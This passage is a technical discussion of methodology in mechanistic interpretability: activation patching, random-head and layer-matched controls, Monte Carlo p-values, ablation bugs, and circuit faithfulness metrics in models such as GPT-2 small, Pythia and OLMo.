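Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of this effect depended on the ignored part of the direction, as in the two-number example. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its ignored part, and Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as a faithful representation of the names' position.

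### The reply and the remaining dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to calling these directions illusions. They mainly argue that removing the ignored part can also make a good direction fail. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input $x$ into the hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs the third number plus twice the second. The output is therefore always $x$, and both sides agree that the third number carries it.

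Patching the third number from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5. But part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patched along this vector instead, the output rose only to 1.8, so the effect was 80% smaller.

That figure depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, but the patching formula needs a length of 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss, but with the rescaled vector the formula gives 5, the full effect. The misleading direction in the toy network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, has the same remainder after rescaling and also passes the test, so the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

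Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result needs explaining. The patch switched only 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they interpret this low rate as a failure to find any structure. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing the behaviour, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually contribute to the answer, so a component matters if patching it halves the difference, even if that alone doesn't switch the answer. One of Wu and colleagues' own results supports this. When they trained a direction in each layer 8 head separately, each direction switched 0% of answers, even though two of those heads are S-inhibition heads.

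Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on that same pair. Such a direction may do no more than make the model return the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found information about the names' position in the residual stream after layer 8, where patching switched 70% of answers, but hardly any in the MLP. They also expect mixed directions to be common in MLPs. The two groups disagree about whether a successful patch along a mixed direction reveals something the model represents or creates a route the model doesn't normally use.

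The two-number example fits either description. Along the diagonals $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the activation contains two copies of the answer, whose effects on the output cancel. Patching one diagonal breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would represent a feature in two cancelling copies. The dispute matters less for a claim about what a component contributes on ordinary prompts, because patching the whole component does nothing under either description. A researcher who patches a direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole component.

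### Carrying a computation into another prompt

Even a whole head's activation may work only in the prompt it came from. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Philip Quirke tested whether such an activation can carry a computation into another prompt. He used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

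After the ablation, classifier and repair tests, he copied heads' outputs from a source prompt to a target prompt that required the opposite computation. For example, the source might be "What time is it two hours after five o'clock?" and the target "What time is it two hours before five o'clock?" If the head's output encodes "add", copying it should change the target's answer from three o'clock to seven.

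In Qwen, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on clock-time questions, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the effect of removing it. Copying that head's output from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition question's answer by 1.209 nats.

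The control with matched context led Quirke to reinterpret this number. In this control, the source and target required the same computation and differed only in their wording or details, so there was no operation to switch, but the log-probability still rose by 1.338. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers, and even of impossible ones, rose too. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad information about the source prompt. The head is in the first layer, so its only input was the source's tokens, and copying its output at every prompt position may well have transferred the source's times as well as its operation.

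In the same-answer control, the source and target had the same answer but required different computations. If patching from these sources has an effect comparable to patching from the opposite computation, that suggests the patch carries the answer or general context. On Mistral's comparison questions, copying the outputs of five heads from the opposite computation reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5%. With same-answer sources, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 60.0%. This control is less decisive on its own because its sources also contain a different computation, which could have caused some of the change. Quirke also patched prompts with their own activations, which had almost no effect, so the patching procedure itself did not cause the drop in accuracy.

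Other heads had almost no effect on the answer. One head that mattered for Mistral's date questions repaired all the damage within its own prompt, but copying its activation to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. Quirke required the top answer to change, and to change more than in the controls. None of the heads he tested met that standard.

A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a successful one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. The first used a function vector, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes as a compact representation of a task that triggers the model to carry it out. Quirke computed one from worked examples and added it to prompts that didn't specify the task. This raised Qwen's success rate on comparisons from 26.7% to 80.0%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison,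 the same vector never changed the outcome. The control shows that the method can supply a missing instruction, but not that it can override an explicit one, which the head experiments required.

For the second, he trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction, keeping only the last digit. All three training runs learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the requested operation in a compact form that he could move. In that model, his intervention overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the most effective random vector of the same size. This shows that an override is possible in principle, but the test involved the residual stream of a tiny model, so it doesn't establish that the method would detect an operation carried by attention heads in Qwen or Llama.

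Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that no portable state exists. He ran the full set of transfer tests on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, using fixed templates and 25 questions of each type. MLPs, larger groups of heads or directions in the residual stream might still carry the operation. He tested one residual-stream direction in Qwen, on problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. A classifier could easily tell which operation was inside the brackets, but adding the direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials from plus to minus and 0 of 32 from minus to plus. With 95% confidence, the true rate for each is below about 11%, which excludes a large effect of this direction at this layer. In one of the two sets of trials, the intervention hardly affected the output, so that zero is weaker evidence.

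Prompt format can also limit transfer. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that worked examples and written instructions produce different task representations, partly through different heads. If a vector fails to transfer between formats, the model may represent the task differently in each. Quirke's head tests kept the template the same, so a difference in format can't explain their failures. However, a positive control based on worked examples may provide little evidence about prompts with explicit instructions.

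## Comparing with random heads on prompts held back

If a researcher tests every head in a model and reports the one with the largest effect, that effect will usually look larger than it is. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for a task, and each measured effect is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The largest of the 144 measurements will average about 0.13 nats, or 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and the five largest will average about 0.11 nats. On new prompts, the same five heads will average about zero. Using four times as many prompts would only halve the error.

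A researcher has to choose heads on one set of prompts, often called the discovery set, and then measure both those heads and random heads on held-out prompts. On the discovery set, the five heads with the largest effects outscore every other set of five by definition, so they would outscore a thousand random sets even if no head had a real effect.

### How much effects vary between prompts

Much of this noise occurs because a component's effect depends on the prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for the edges of GPT-2 small. For each prompt, they replaced the value passed along one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt and recorded the change in the output. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates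 the same effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

If an edge's effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation half the mean, about 2% of prompts show an effect opposite to the average. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the figure is 16%. The average itself is much more certain, because 100 prompts reduce its standard error to 5% of the mean in the first case and 10% in the second. Ranking edges needs more precision. If two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, a researcher using 100 prompts would rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, assuming independent errors.

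A method that keeps only the top edges can therefore return a different circuit each time. Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, with three models and three tasks. They compared circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also point out that a circuit may be unstable because the data are too noisy or because several different circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

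Repeating one prompt many times gives no information about this variation. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied a Llama model that wrongly calls 9.11 bigger than 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but answers correctly in a simpler one. Copying the attention output of layer 10 from the simpler format repaired the answer in 1,000 of 1,000 trials, and Sandoval reports a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But the trials repeated the same question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, so the sample is one prompt and the interval describes only how reliably the computation repeats.

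Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model made no error on three of them, so there was nothing to repair, and on the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11, the repair never worked. One success and one failure are very little support for the paper's main claim that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison and odd-numbered heads don't. The claim would need strong evidence, because the numbering of heads is largely arbitrary.

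### A hook in the wrong place

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small shows what a more careful comparison involves, beginning with the code. To ablate a head, researchers usually attach a hook, a short function that changes an activation while the model runs. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the model joins them into a vector of 768 before applying the output projection. If $z_h$ is head $h$'s part of that vector and $W_h$ is the part of the projection that acts on it, the layer's attention output is

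$$o = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_h z_h.$$

Ablating head $h$ means setting $z_h$ to zero, which removes the term $W_h z_h$. Huang audited an existing implementation that instead set 64 numbers of $o$ to zero, in the positions the head's numbers had occupied before the projection. After the projection, each of those 64 numbers could contain contributions from all 12 heads.

For example, a layer might have two heads that produce the numbers 3 and 1. Its first output is the first head's number plus twice the second's, and its second output is the first head's number minus the second's, so $o = (5, 2)$. Ablating the first head correctly gives $(2, -1)$. The misplaced hook zeroes the first output instead and gives $(0, 2)$, which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

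Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057. The methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap, which would happen about 84% of the time with unrelated rankings. The two measurements of a head differed by 0.067 nats on average. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

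Held-out prompts and random controls wouldn't have exposed this mistake. If the model depends on a particular slice of the output, zeroing that slice will also reduce performance on new prompts, and will do so more than zeroing random slices. Huang's code therefore checks directly that the hook zeroes the requested head's activations at the input to the projection, that it leaves the other heads' activations unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output. Checking only that the logits change wouldn't catch the mistake, because the misplaced hook changes them too.

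### When accuracy can't show the effect

GPT-2 small gave the right word on 99.5% of the copying prompts and the right sum on none of the arithmetic prompts, which had the form "Q: 7+5=". No ablation can lower an accuracy of zero. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can make the model much less confident without changing which word it ranks first.

Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer. On the copying task it averaged −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. A loss of 0.41 nats, the average effect of Huang's chosen heads, would lower this to about 29%, and the right word could still be the most likely one. On arithmetic the average was −7.44 nats, or about 0.06%, which leaves room to measure a further drop.

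Arithmetic is a poor control task even when scored by log-probability, because the model can't do these sums and so has no working computation to damage. Removing a head might change the probability of the correct answer just by making the model more or less likely to output a number. A better test of general damage would use non-repeating text that the model predicts about as well as it predicts copied text.

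All-or-nothing scoring can also make a gradual effect look sudden. Sandoval reports a sharp threshold, where seven even-numbered heads never repair the answer and eight always do. With one prompt at temperature 0, the success rate should be either 0% or 100%, so a steady rise in the right answer's logit would appear as a jump. Plotting the logit difference against the number of heads would show whether the effect is gradual or sudden.

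### Random and layer-matched heads

Huang used 100 copying prompts to choose five heads and another 100 to measure them. The 144 effects had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves, so the choice of heads depended little on which prompts were used. But both halves came from the same template, so this agreement doesn't rule out a positional explanation.

The table gives the average effect of removing one head from each set, measured on held-out prompts. The range for the chosen heads is a 95% confidence interval for variation due to the choice of prompts. For the controls, the range covers the middle 90% of 1,000 random sets, so it shows how much the effect varies with the choice of heads.

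| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen five | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
| Random five, any layer | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Random five, same layers | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

Layer-matched sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. In GPT-2 small, that meant three heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. Huang excluded all five chosen heads from these sets, since otherwise a chosen head could serve as its own control. This left 10,164 possible sets.

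To turn such a comparison into a p-value, suppose that $k$ of $B$ control sets have an effect at least as large as the chosen set's. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

The added ones count the chosen set itself. If the chosen set is no different from the controls, it is equally likely to take any rank among the $B+1$ sets, so its chance of coming first is $1/(B+1)$. Without the correction, a researcher whose controls all did worse would report $p = 0$, which no finite number of controls can justify. None of Huang's 1,000 sets of either kind did as well as the chosen heads, so $p = 1/1001$, or about 0.001.

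Huang removed the heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so 144 measurements were enough to build all the control sets. The p-value therefore applies to the average effect of removing a single head. Removing all five together could do more or less damage than expected from the separate effects.

The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker, since $p$ rose from 0.078 to 0.274 in the larger rerun. The effect on copying still exceeded both kinds of control in that rerun.

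In the first run, the chosen heads' effect was only 0.139 nats larger on copying than on arithmetic. Removing them must therefore have lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by 0.273 nats, compared with about 0.018 for random heads. The chosen heads matter more than most heads on both tasks, as one would expect if they supply something the model needs for many kinds of text. In DistilGPT2, however, the difference between the tasks was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it. Huang drew the random heads for this test from any layer. Layer-matched sets would show whether other early heads have the same broad effect.

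### Too few control sets

With five control sets, the p-value can't go below 1/6 (about 0.17), however large the effect is. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 sets, and 0.01 requires at least 99. Five is still a common choice. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, averages the results of five random selections for each number of ablated heads.

Comparing chosen heads with a single random set can be misleading because the effects of random sets can vary widely. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in models that take both pictures and text. They used 12 methods to select 100 heads each, then forced each set's attention onto either the picture with the right answer or a wrong one. The difference in the right answer's probability between these two conditions ranged from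 −0.30 to 0.17 for the chosen sets and from −0.34 to 0.84 for individual random sets from the same layers. With 20 control sets for each method, none of the chosen sets was significantly better than random.

Testing several sets of heads requires more controls than testing one. Kadir and Sonntag also blocked each set's attention to the image, to see whether the model needed it. They made 12 comparisons, so their correction multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 20 controls, the smallest possible corrected p-value is $12/21 \approx 0.57$, so even a very large effect could not be significant. For two of the sets they drew 250 controls, and both chosen sets beat all of them. The corrected p-value was $12/251 \approx 0.048$, just under the 0.05 threshold.

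### Xu's closure test

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Yongzhong Xu asked whether heads that are active together form a circuit. For each prompt, Xu recorded the largest weight in each head's attention pattern, then grouped heads whose attention tended to be sharp on the same prompts. In a "closure test", Xu zeroed a group's outputs and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size.

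Four groups came from OLMo and Pythia, two ordinary, or "dense", models with about a billion parameters each. The tests used either natural text or artificial sequences with a repeated pattern.

| Test | Heads removed | Change in loss | Controls, mean and standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 |
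| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 |

Xu counts all four tests as passes, though the second only as a weak one. Each group did more damage than any of its controls, so each test has $p = 1/6$. The four results together are stronger evidence, since the probability of all four groups ranking first by chance would be 1 in 1,296 if the tests were independent. They aren't fully independent, because each model was used in two of them.

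The z-score is the distance between the group's effect and the controls' average, divided by the controls' standard deviation. OLMo's score on natural text was as high as 36.4 because the five controls happened to be very close together, a point Xu also makes. The change in loss was smaller than in the artificial test. With the artificial test's standard deviation of 0.69, the score would have been about 2.3.

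Five values also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. A normal table gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 for a z-score of 1.83. If the controls are normally distributed, allowing for the uncertainty of estimating from only five of them raises the p-value to about 0.085.

Two other features of the tests make the passes weaker evidence. On the artificial sequences, OLMo chose the right token only 1% of the time. Its loss was already 9.47 and Pythia's was 9.92, compared with about 10.8 for guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, so the removed heads had very little successful induction to support. On natural text, the groups were all in the first few layers, while the controls seem to have come from anywhere in the model, so a general need for early heads could explain part of the difference.

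Xu recommends the right token's logit as the main measure, largely because of the Pythia result on natural text. There the loss rose by only 0.05, while the logit fell by 3.00, with a z-score of −52.5. Xu's explanation is that later layers partly made up for the missing heads. But the loss is itself calculated from the logits:

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_v e^{\text{logit}_v} - \text{logit}_{\text{right}}.$$

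If the right token's logit falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by 0.05, the log-sum-exp of all the logits must have fallen by 2.95. Most of the drop was therefore shared with competing tokens, and lowering every logit equally doesn't change any probability. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so removing the heads had some effect on the answers. The logit difference would measure that effect better than a single logit.

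### A cluster that passed a statistical test but not an ablation

The fifth group came from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised MLPs. On natural text, the groups of heads that Xu found in OLMoE matched the heads' attention types, such as previous-token or first-token, barely better than chance. They scored 0.006 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

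Xu then sorted the 2,000 prompts into four classes by the experts they used and repeated the grouping in each class. One class of 637 prompts scored 0.191. To check whether smaller classes alone would produce such a score, Xu also divided the prompts at random ten times. The highest score in each division averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. Xu reports the result as three standard deviations above chance, but with only ten random divisions the Monte Carlo p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so even this result is less certain than the reported figure suggests.

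Xu removed a group of 22 heads found in that class. The loss fell by 0.65 on the class's own prompts and by 1.25 on the other prompts, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for the random controls. Removing the group had an unusually large effect, but it improved the predictions, especially on prompts outside the class.

The two comparisons have different null hypotheses, so a good result on one can't replace the other. Random divisions of the prompts test whether sorting by expert reveals real structure in the heads' activity, while random sets of heads test whether the group matters more to the output than other heads do. A two-sided test would have missed the problem because it treats an unusually large improvement like unusually large damage. Xu's rule required damage, so the group failed, at least under zero ablation.

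### Attention patterns and effects during training

Xu also tested checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, Xu took heads that have a certain attention pattern in the finished model, measured how strong the pattern was, and ran the closure test. Pattern strength is attention to the expected token relative to attention to a random position, and Xu counts 30 or more as a clear pattern. Positive z-scores for loss and negative ones for accuracy mean more damage than in the controls.

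| Model and training so far | Heads | Pattern strength | z-score, loss | z-score, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, one step | First-token | 1.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion tokens | Previous-token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia, 2 billion tokens | First-token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo, 2 billion tokens | First-token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |

In the second row, the previous-token heads had a very clear pattern, but removing them did no damage, possibly because later heads, such as induction heads, had not yet learned to use their output. In the last row, removing the first-token heads hurt accuracy before they attended preferentially to the first token. Xu describes this as function appearing before the pattern.

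That description goes beyond what the experiment shows. The heads were already useful at 2 billion tokens, but they may have been doing a different job then than in the finished model. The loss in that row doesn't support the description either. The result is still a good reason not to measure a head's importance by the strength of its pattern.

### Untrained models as a null

The first row of the table checks the procedure, because a model after one training step has learned almost nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such comparisons for the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many points without correcting for their number.

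The paper trains linear classifiers on the layers of BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It does the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights are random. Classifiers on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a classifier can learn that the vectors for certain words go with bad reviews. For identifying parts of speech, only the trained model's middle layers beat the random copies.

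What the comparison tests depends on which parts of the model the researcher randomises. In an experiment on the locations of places, the paper randomises Pythia-160M's layers but keeps its trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and 38% was still recoverable after they passed through the random layers. Only the trained model's improvement over this baseline can count as something its layers computed.

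For attention heads, an untrained model is most useful for checking scores and search methods that might give a positive result for any network. For example, every head in an untrained model got high block-swap scores as both positional and symbolic. In ablation tests, an untrained model is much easier to beat, because it can't copy words from a list and removing its heads can hardly make it worse at copying. A larger drop in a trained model is therefore little evidence that the chosen heads are special. Testing that requires a comparison with random heads in the same model.

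### Choosing which heads to compare with

Random heads from the whole model may be too weak a control if the chosen heads are in an important layer. Even random heads from the same layer may be too weak if the chosen heads are unusually active for that layer. Some researchers therefore also match heads by how much they attend to certain tokens or by the size of their outputs. The choice of control can change the result considerably.

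- Kadir and Sonntag drew additional random heads that matched the chosen ones in both layer and attention to the image. This removed none of the effects they had found by blocking attention, so attending strongly to the image wasn't enough to explain them.
- *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) studies how similar models compare two images, and trains selected heads to improve this. In one of four comparisons, heads matched for attention between the images closed about 40% of the gap between layer-matched random heads and the selected ones. In the other three they did about as well as random heads.
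- *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examines a head in layer 26 of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Removing it did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with activations of similar size. Compared with heads whose output projections had similar size, the ratio was only 1.2. Most of its apparent importance may therefore come from having large output weights.

The table sets out what each comparison can exclude.

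| Comparison | Rival it can exclude | A rival that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads from any layer | Removing almost any head does this much damage | The chosen heads' layers matter for everything |
| Random heads from the same layers | The layers' general importance | The chosen heads are unusually active |
| Heads with similar attention to the relevant tokens | Attending to those tokens is enough | The chosen heads write larger outputs |
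| Heads with outputs of similar size | Removing any large output does this much damage | The chosen heads matter for every task |
| The same heads on another task | General damage | The two tasks differ in difficulty |
| The same analysis of an untrained model | The method finds such heads in any network | The chosen heads are generally important |

None of these comparisons can rule out that a head is just following a pattern in the template. Such a head does help the model on held-out prompts from the same template, so it can beat every kind of control.

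Matching controls too closely can hide a real effect. If the claim is about induction heads and the controls have similar induction scores, the controls are probably induction heads too. The chosen heads may then do no better than the controls because all of them perform induction, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that none of them does. Close matching also leaves fewer heads to draw from. If all five chosen heads are in one layer of GPT-2 small and the controls must come from the same layer, only seven heads remain, which make 21 sets of five. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/22, or about 0.045. The sets also overlap, so a single important head among the seven would appear in 15 of them.

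## Checking a whole circuit on new prompts and models

A comparison with random heads can show that the chosen heads matter. A circuit claim also implies that the named components, connected as stated, can do the task without the rest of the model. To test this, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If most of it remains, the researcher repeats the test on new prompts or another model.

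### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria for their indirect object circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average after ablating everything outside the circuit $C$. The circuit is faithful if the two are close. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's about 3.10, so

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \approx 0.87.$$

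Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself and a small circuit can be faithful while missing a backup component. Completeness requires that removing components affect the circuit and the model alike, so $F(C \setminus K)$ should be close to $F(M \setminus K)$ for every set $K$ of the circuit's components. Minimality requires that, for each component $v$, there is some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well as $K$ clearly changes the circuit's score.

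Suppose heads A and B can each do the task alone.

| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit with only A | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | works | works | works |
| A | works | fails | works |
| B | works | works | works |
| Both | fails | fails | fails |

Suppose a model can do a task with either of two heads, A and B. A circuit with only A is faithful but incomplete, because removing A breaks the circuit but not the full model. In a circuit with both heads, removing B alone has no effect, but B still passes the minimality test because removing it matters once A is gone. The completeness and minimality tests both involve removing subsets of the circuit's heads. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can check only some of them.

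Papers don't all use these words the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, minimality is the share of the model's connections that the circuit contains.

### What the 87% depends on

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the indirect object measurement with different procedures. Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of heads and connections but ablated only heads, which left every connection between the retained heads intact, including some outside the claimed circuit, such as those from previous-token heads to name movers. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the figure rose to almost 150%. This is a worse match to the full model, because the isolated circuit favours the right name much more strongly than the full model does.

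The 87% figure also depends on when the researcher takes the average. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. The averages are 3.5 and 3, so the ratio of averages is 86%. The ratios for the individual prompts are 67% and 200%, and their average is 133%. The 87% is a ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues consider the average of ratios more natural, and it gave a substantially different result. But a prompt on which the full model's difference is close to zero can produce an enormous ratio. Some prompts scored above 10,000%, and few were near 100%. Plotting the ratio for each prompt avoids relying on either average.

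The score also depended on the mix of name orders, because one of the two orders consistently scored higher than the other. It also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, and a mean over about four prompts reproduced the 87%. Miller and colleagues suggest that a mean over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards wrong answers, which a mean over many prompts wouldn't do.

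Miller and colleagues' clearest case for the effect of token positions is the docstring circuit, found in a small attention-only model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The original test replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with resampled ones, and the circuit was right on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. But each connection in the claimed circuit operates at a specific token. When Miller and colleagues kept the connections only at those tokens, the score dropped sharply. The connection-level circuit's score rose sharply again when they used mean activations instead of resampled ones.

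Some of these choices have a right answer. If a claim names connections and positions, the test should ablate everything except those connections at those positions. The choice of replacement values has no such answer, because it changes the task. A faithful circuit has to include the components that determine that the next word should be a name if the replacement values are zeros, but not if they are means over similar sentences, which preserve that information.

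A good search method can look bad if it ablates the model differently from how the correct circuit was defined. An earlier study tested three methods on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but searched with resampled activations, and two of the methods ablated whole components even though the correct circuits consisted of connections. After Miller and colleagues made the definitions and searches match, all three methods found the correct circuits exactly.

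In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned such requirements into statistical tests for preservation (the circuit alone keeps the behaviour), localization (removing the circuit removes the behaviour) and minimality. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which cites their results, many published circuits don't pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

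The 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* each outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections. But the random sets didn't have to form a path from the input to the output, so many may have been unable to do the task.

### When ablation changes how the circuit runs

Ablating the components outside a circuit can change the inputs to the components inside it. For example, a name mover in the circuit may get part of its query from a component outside it, and the ablation replaces that part with values from another prompt, an average or zeros. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They asked whether it can give a circuit a higher faithfulness score than another circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

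They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might do better just because it contains more of the model. Four tasks used pretrained models with published circuits: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, completing docstrings and completing acronyms. Ten more came from InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known computations. The faithfulness score was the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model on 100 prompts, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The behavioural measure was how often, on 100 other prompts, the circuit gave the full model's answer (or, for comparing years, named a later year). A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better behaviour had the lower faithfulness score.

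Geng and colleagues first made the circuits by hand, swapping some components of a known circuit for others, so a search method couldn't have caused any misranking. On the year task, the score misranked 4.4% of pairs when it used resampled activations and 53.4% when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse at the task.

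They then ran four automatic search methods. For the four tasks with pretrained models, the table gives the share of misranked pairs and then the average loss in behaviour from picking the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

| Search method | Score with resampled activations | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 44.1% (4.1 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1 points) | 37.6% (1.4 points) |
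| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9 points) | 39.9% (1.4 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0 points) | 42.9% (11.8 points) |

The losses in the middle column are small. Each prompt ran with activations from three other prompts, so for a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three of 300 answers. Some of these reversals may be sampling noise, and others may reflect the difference between matching a whole probability distribution and matching its top answer, which Geng and colleagues acknowledge.

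The behavioural measure also depends on ablation. A circuit can't run without some input in place of the missing components, and Geng and colleagues always used resampled activations for this measure. The high rates in the right-hand column therefore mean that a score based on zeros often disagrees with behaviour under resampling, and neither condition is the model's ordinary run.

To test whether the altered inputs cause the reversals, the researchers selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts and had a behavioural gap of at least half a point. They left the two circuits in each pair unchanged but restored the full model's original signals on some of the connections outside them. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections, from 80% of the eligible groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a success only if restoring it reversed the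 ranking on the first set of prompts and then on the second.

Restoring a selection of the groups worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been misranked under resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. At that level, the first successful selection typically covered the inputs to one component.

Restoring signals can therefore reverse a wrong ranking without changing the circuits. The second set of prompts guards against repairs that work only on the first set. But with 50 attempts per pair, some close rankings might flip under almost any disturbance. Applying the same restorations to correctly ranked pairs would show how often this reverses a correct ranking. The restored signals can also carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues present the method as a diagnosis rather than a better faithfulness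 score.

Their results also show that published circuits can differ widely on a single measure. The indirect object circuit gave the full model's answer 99% of the time, but the docstring circuit did so only 34% of the time. Some searches found circuits of the same size as the docstring circuit that did slightly better.

### Circuits from different inputs

If a search finds one circuit for common words and another for rare words, the model may use two mechanisms, or the search may have picked two parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture of all four. The study ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models.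 ACDC goes through the model's connections one by one and removes those that hardly change the output when taken out.

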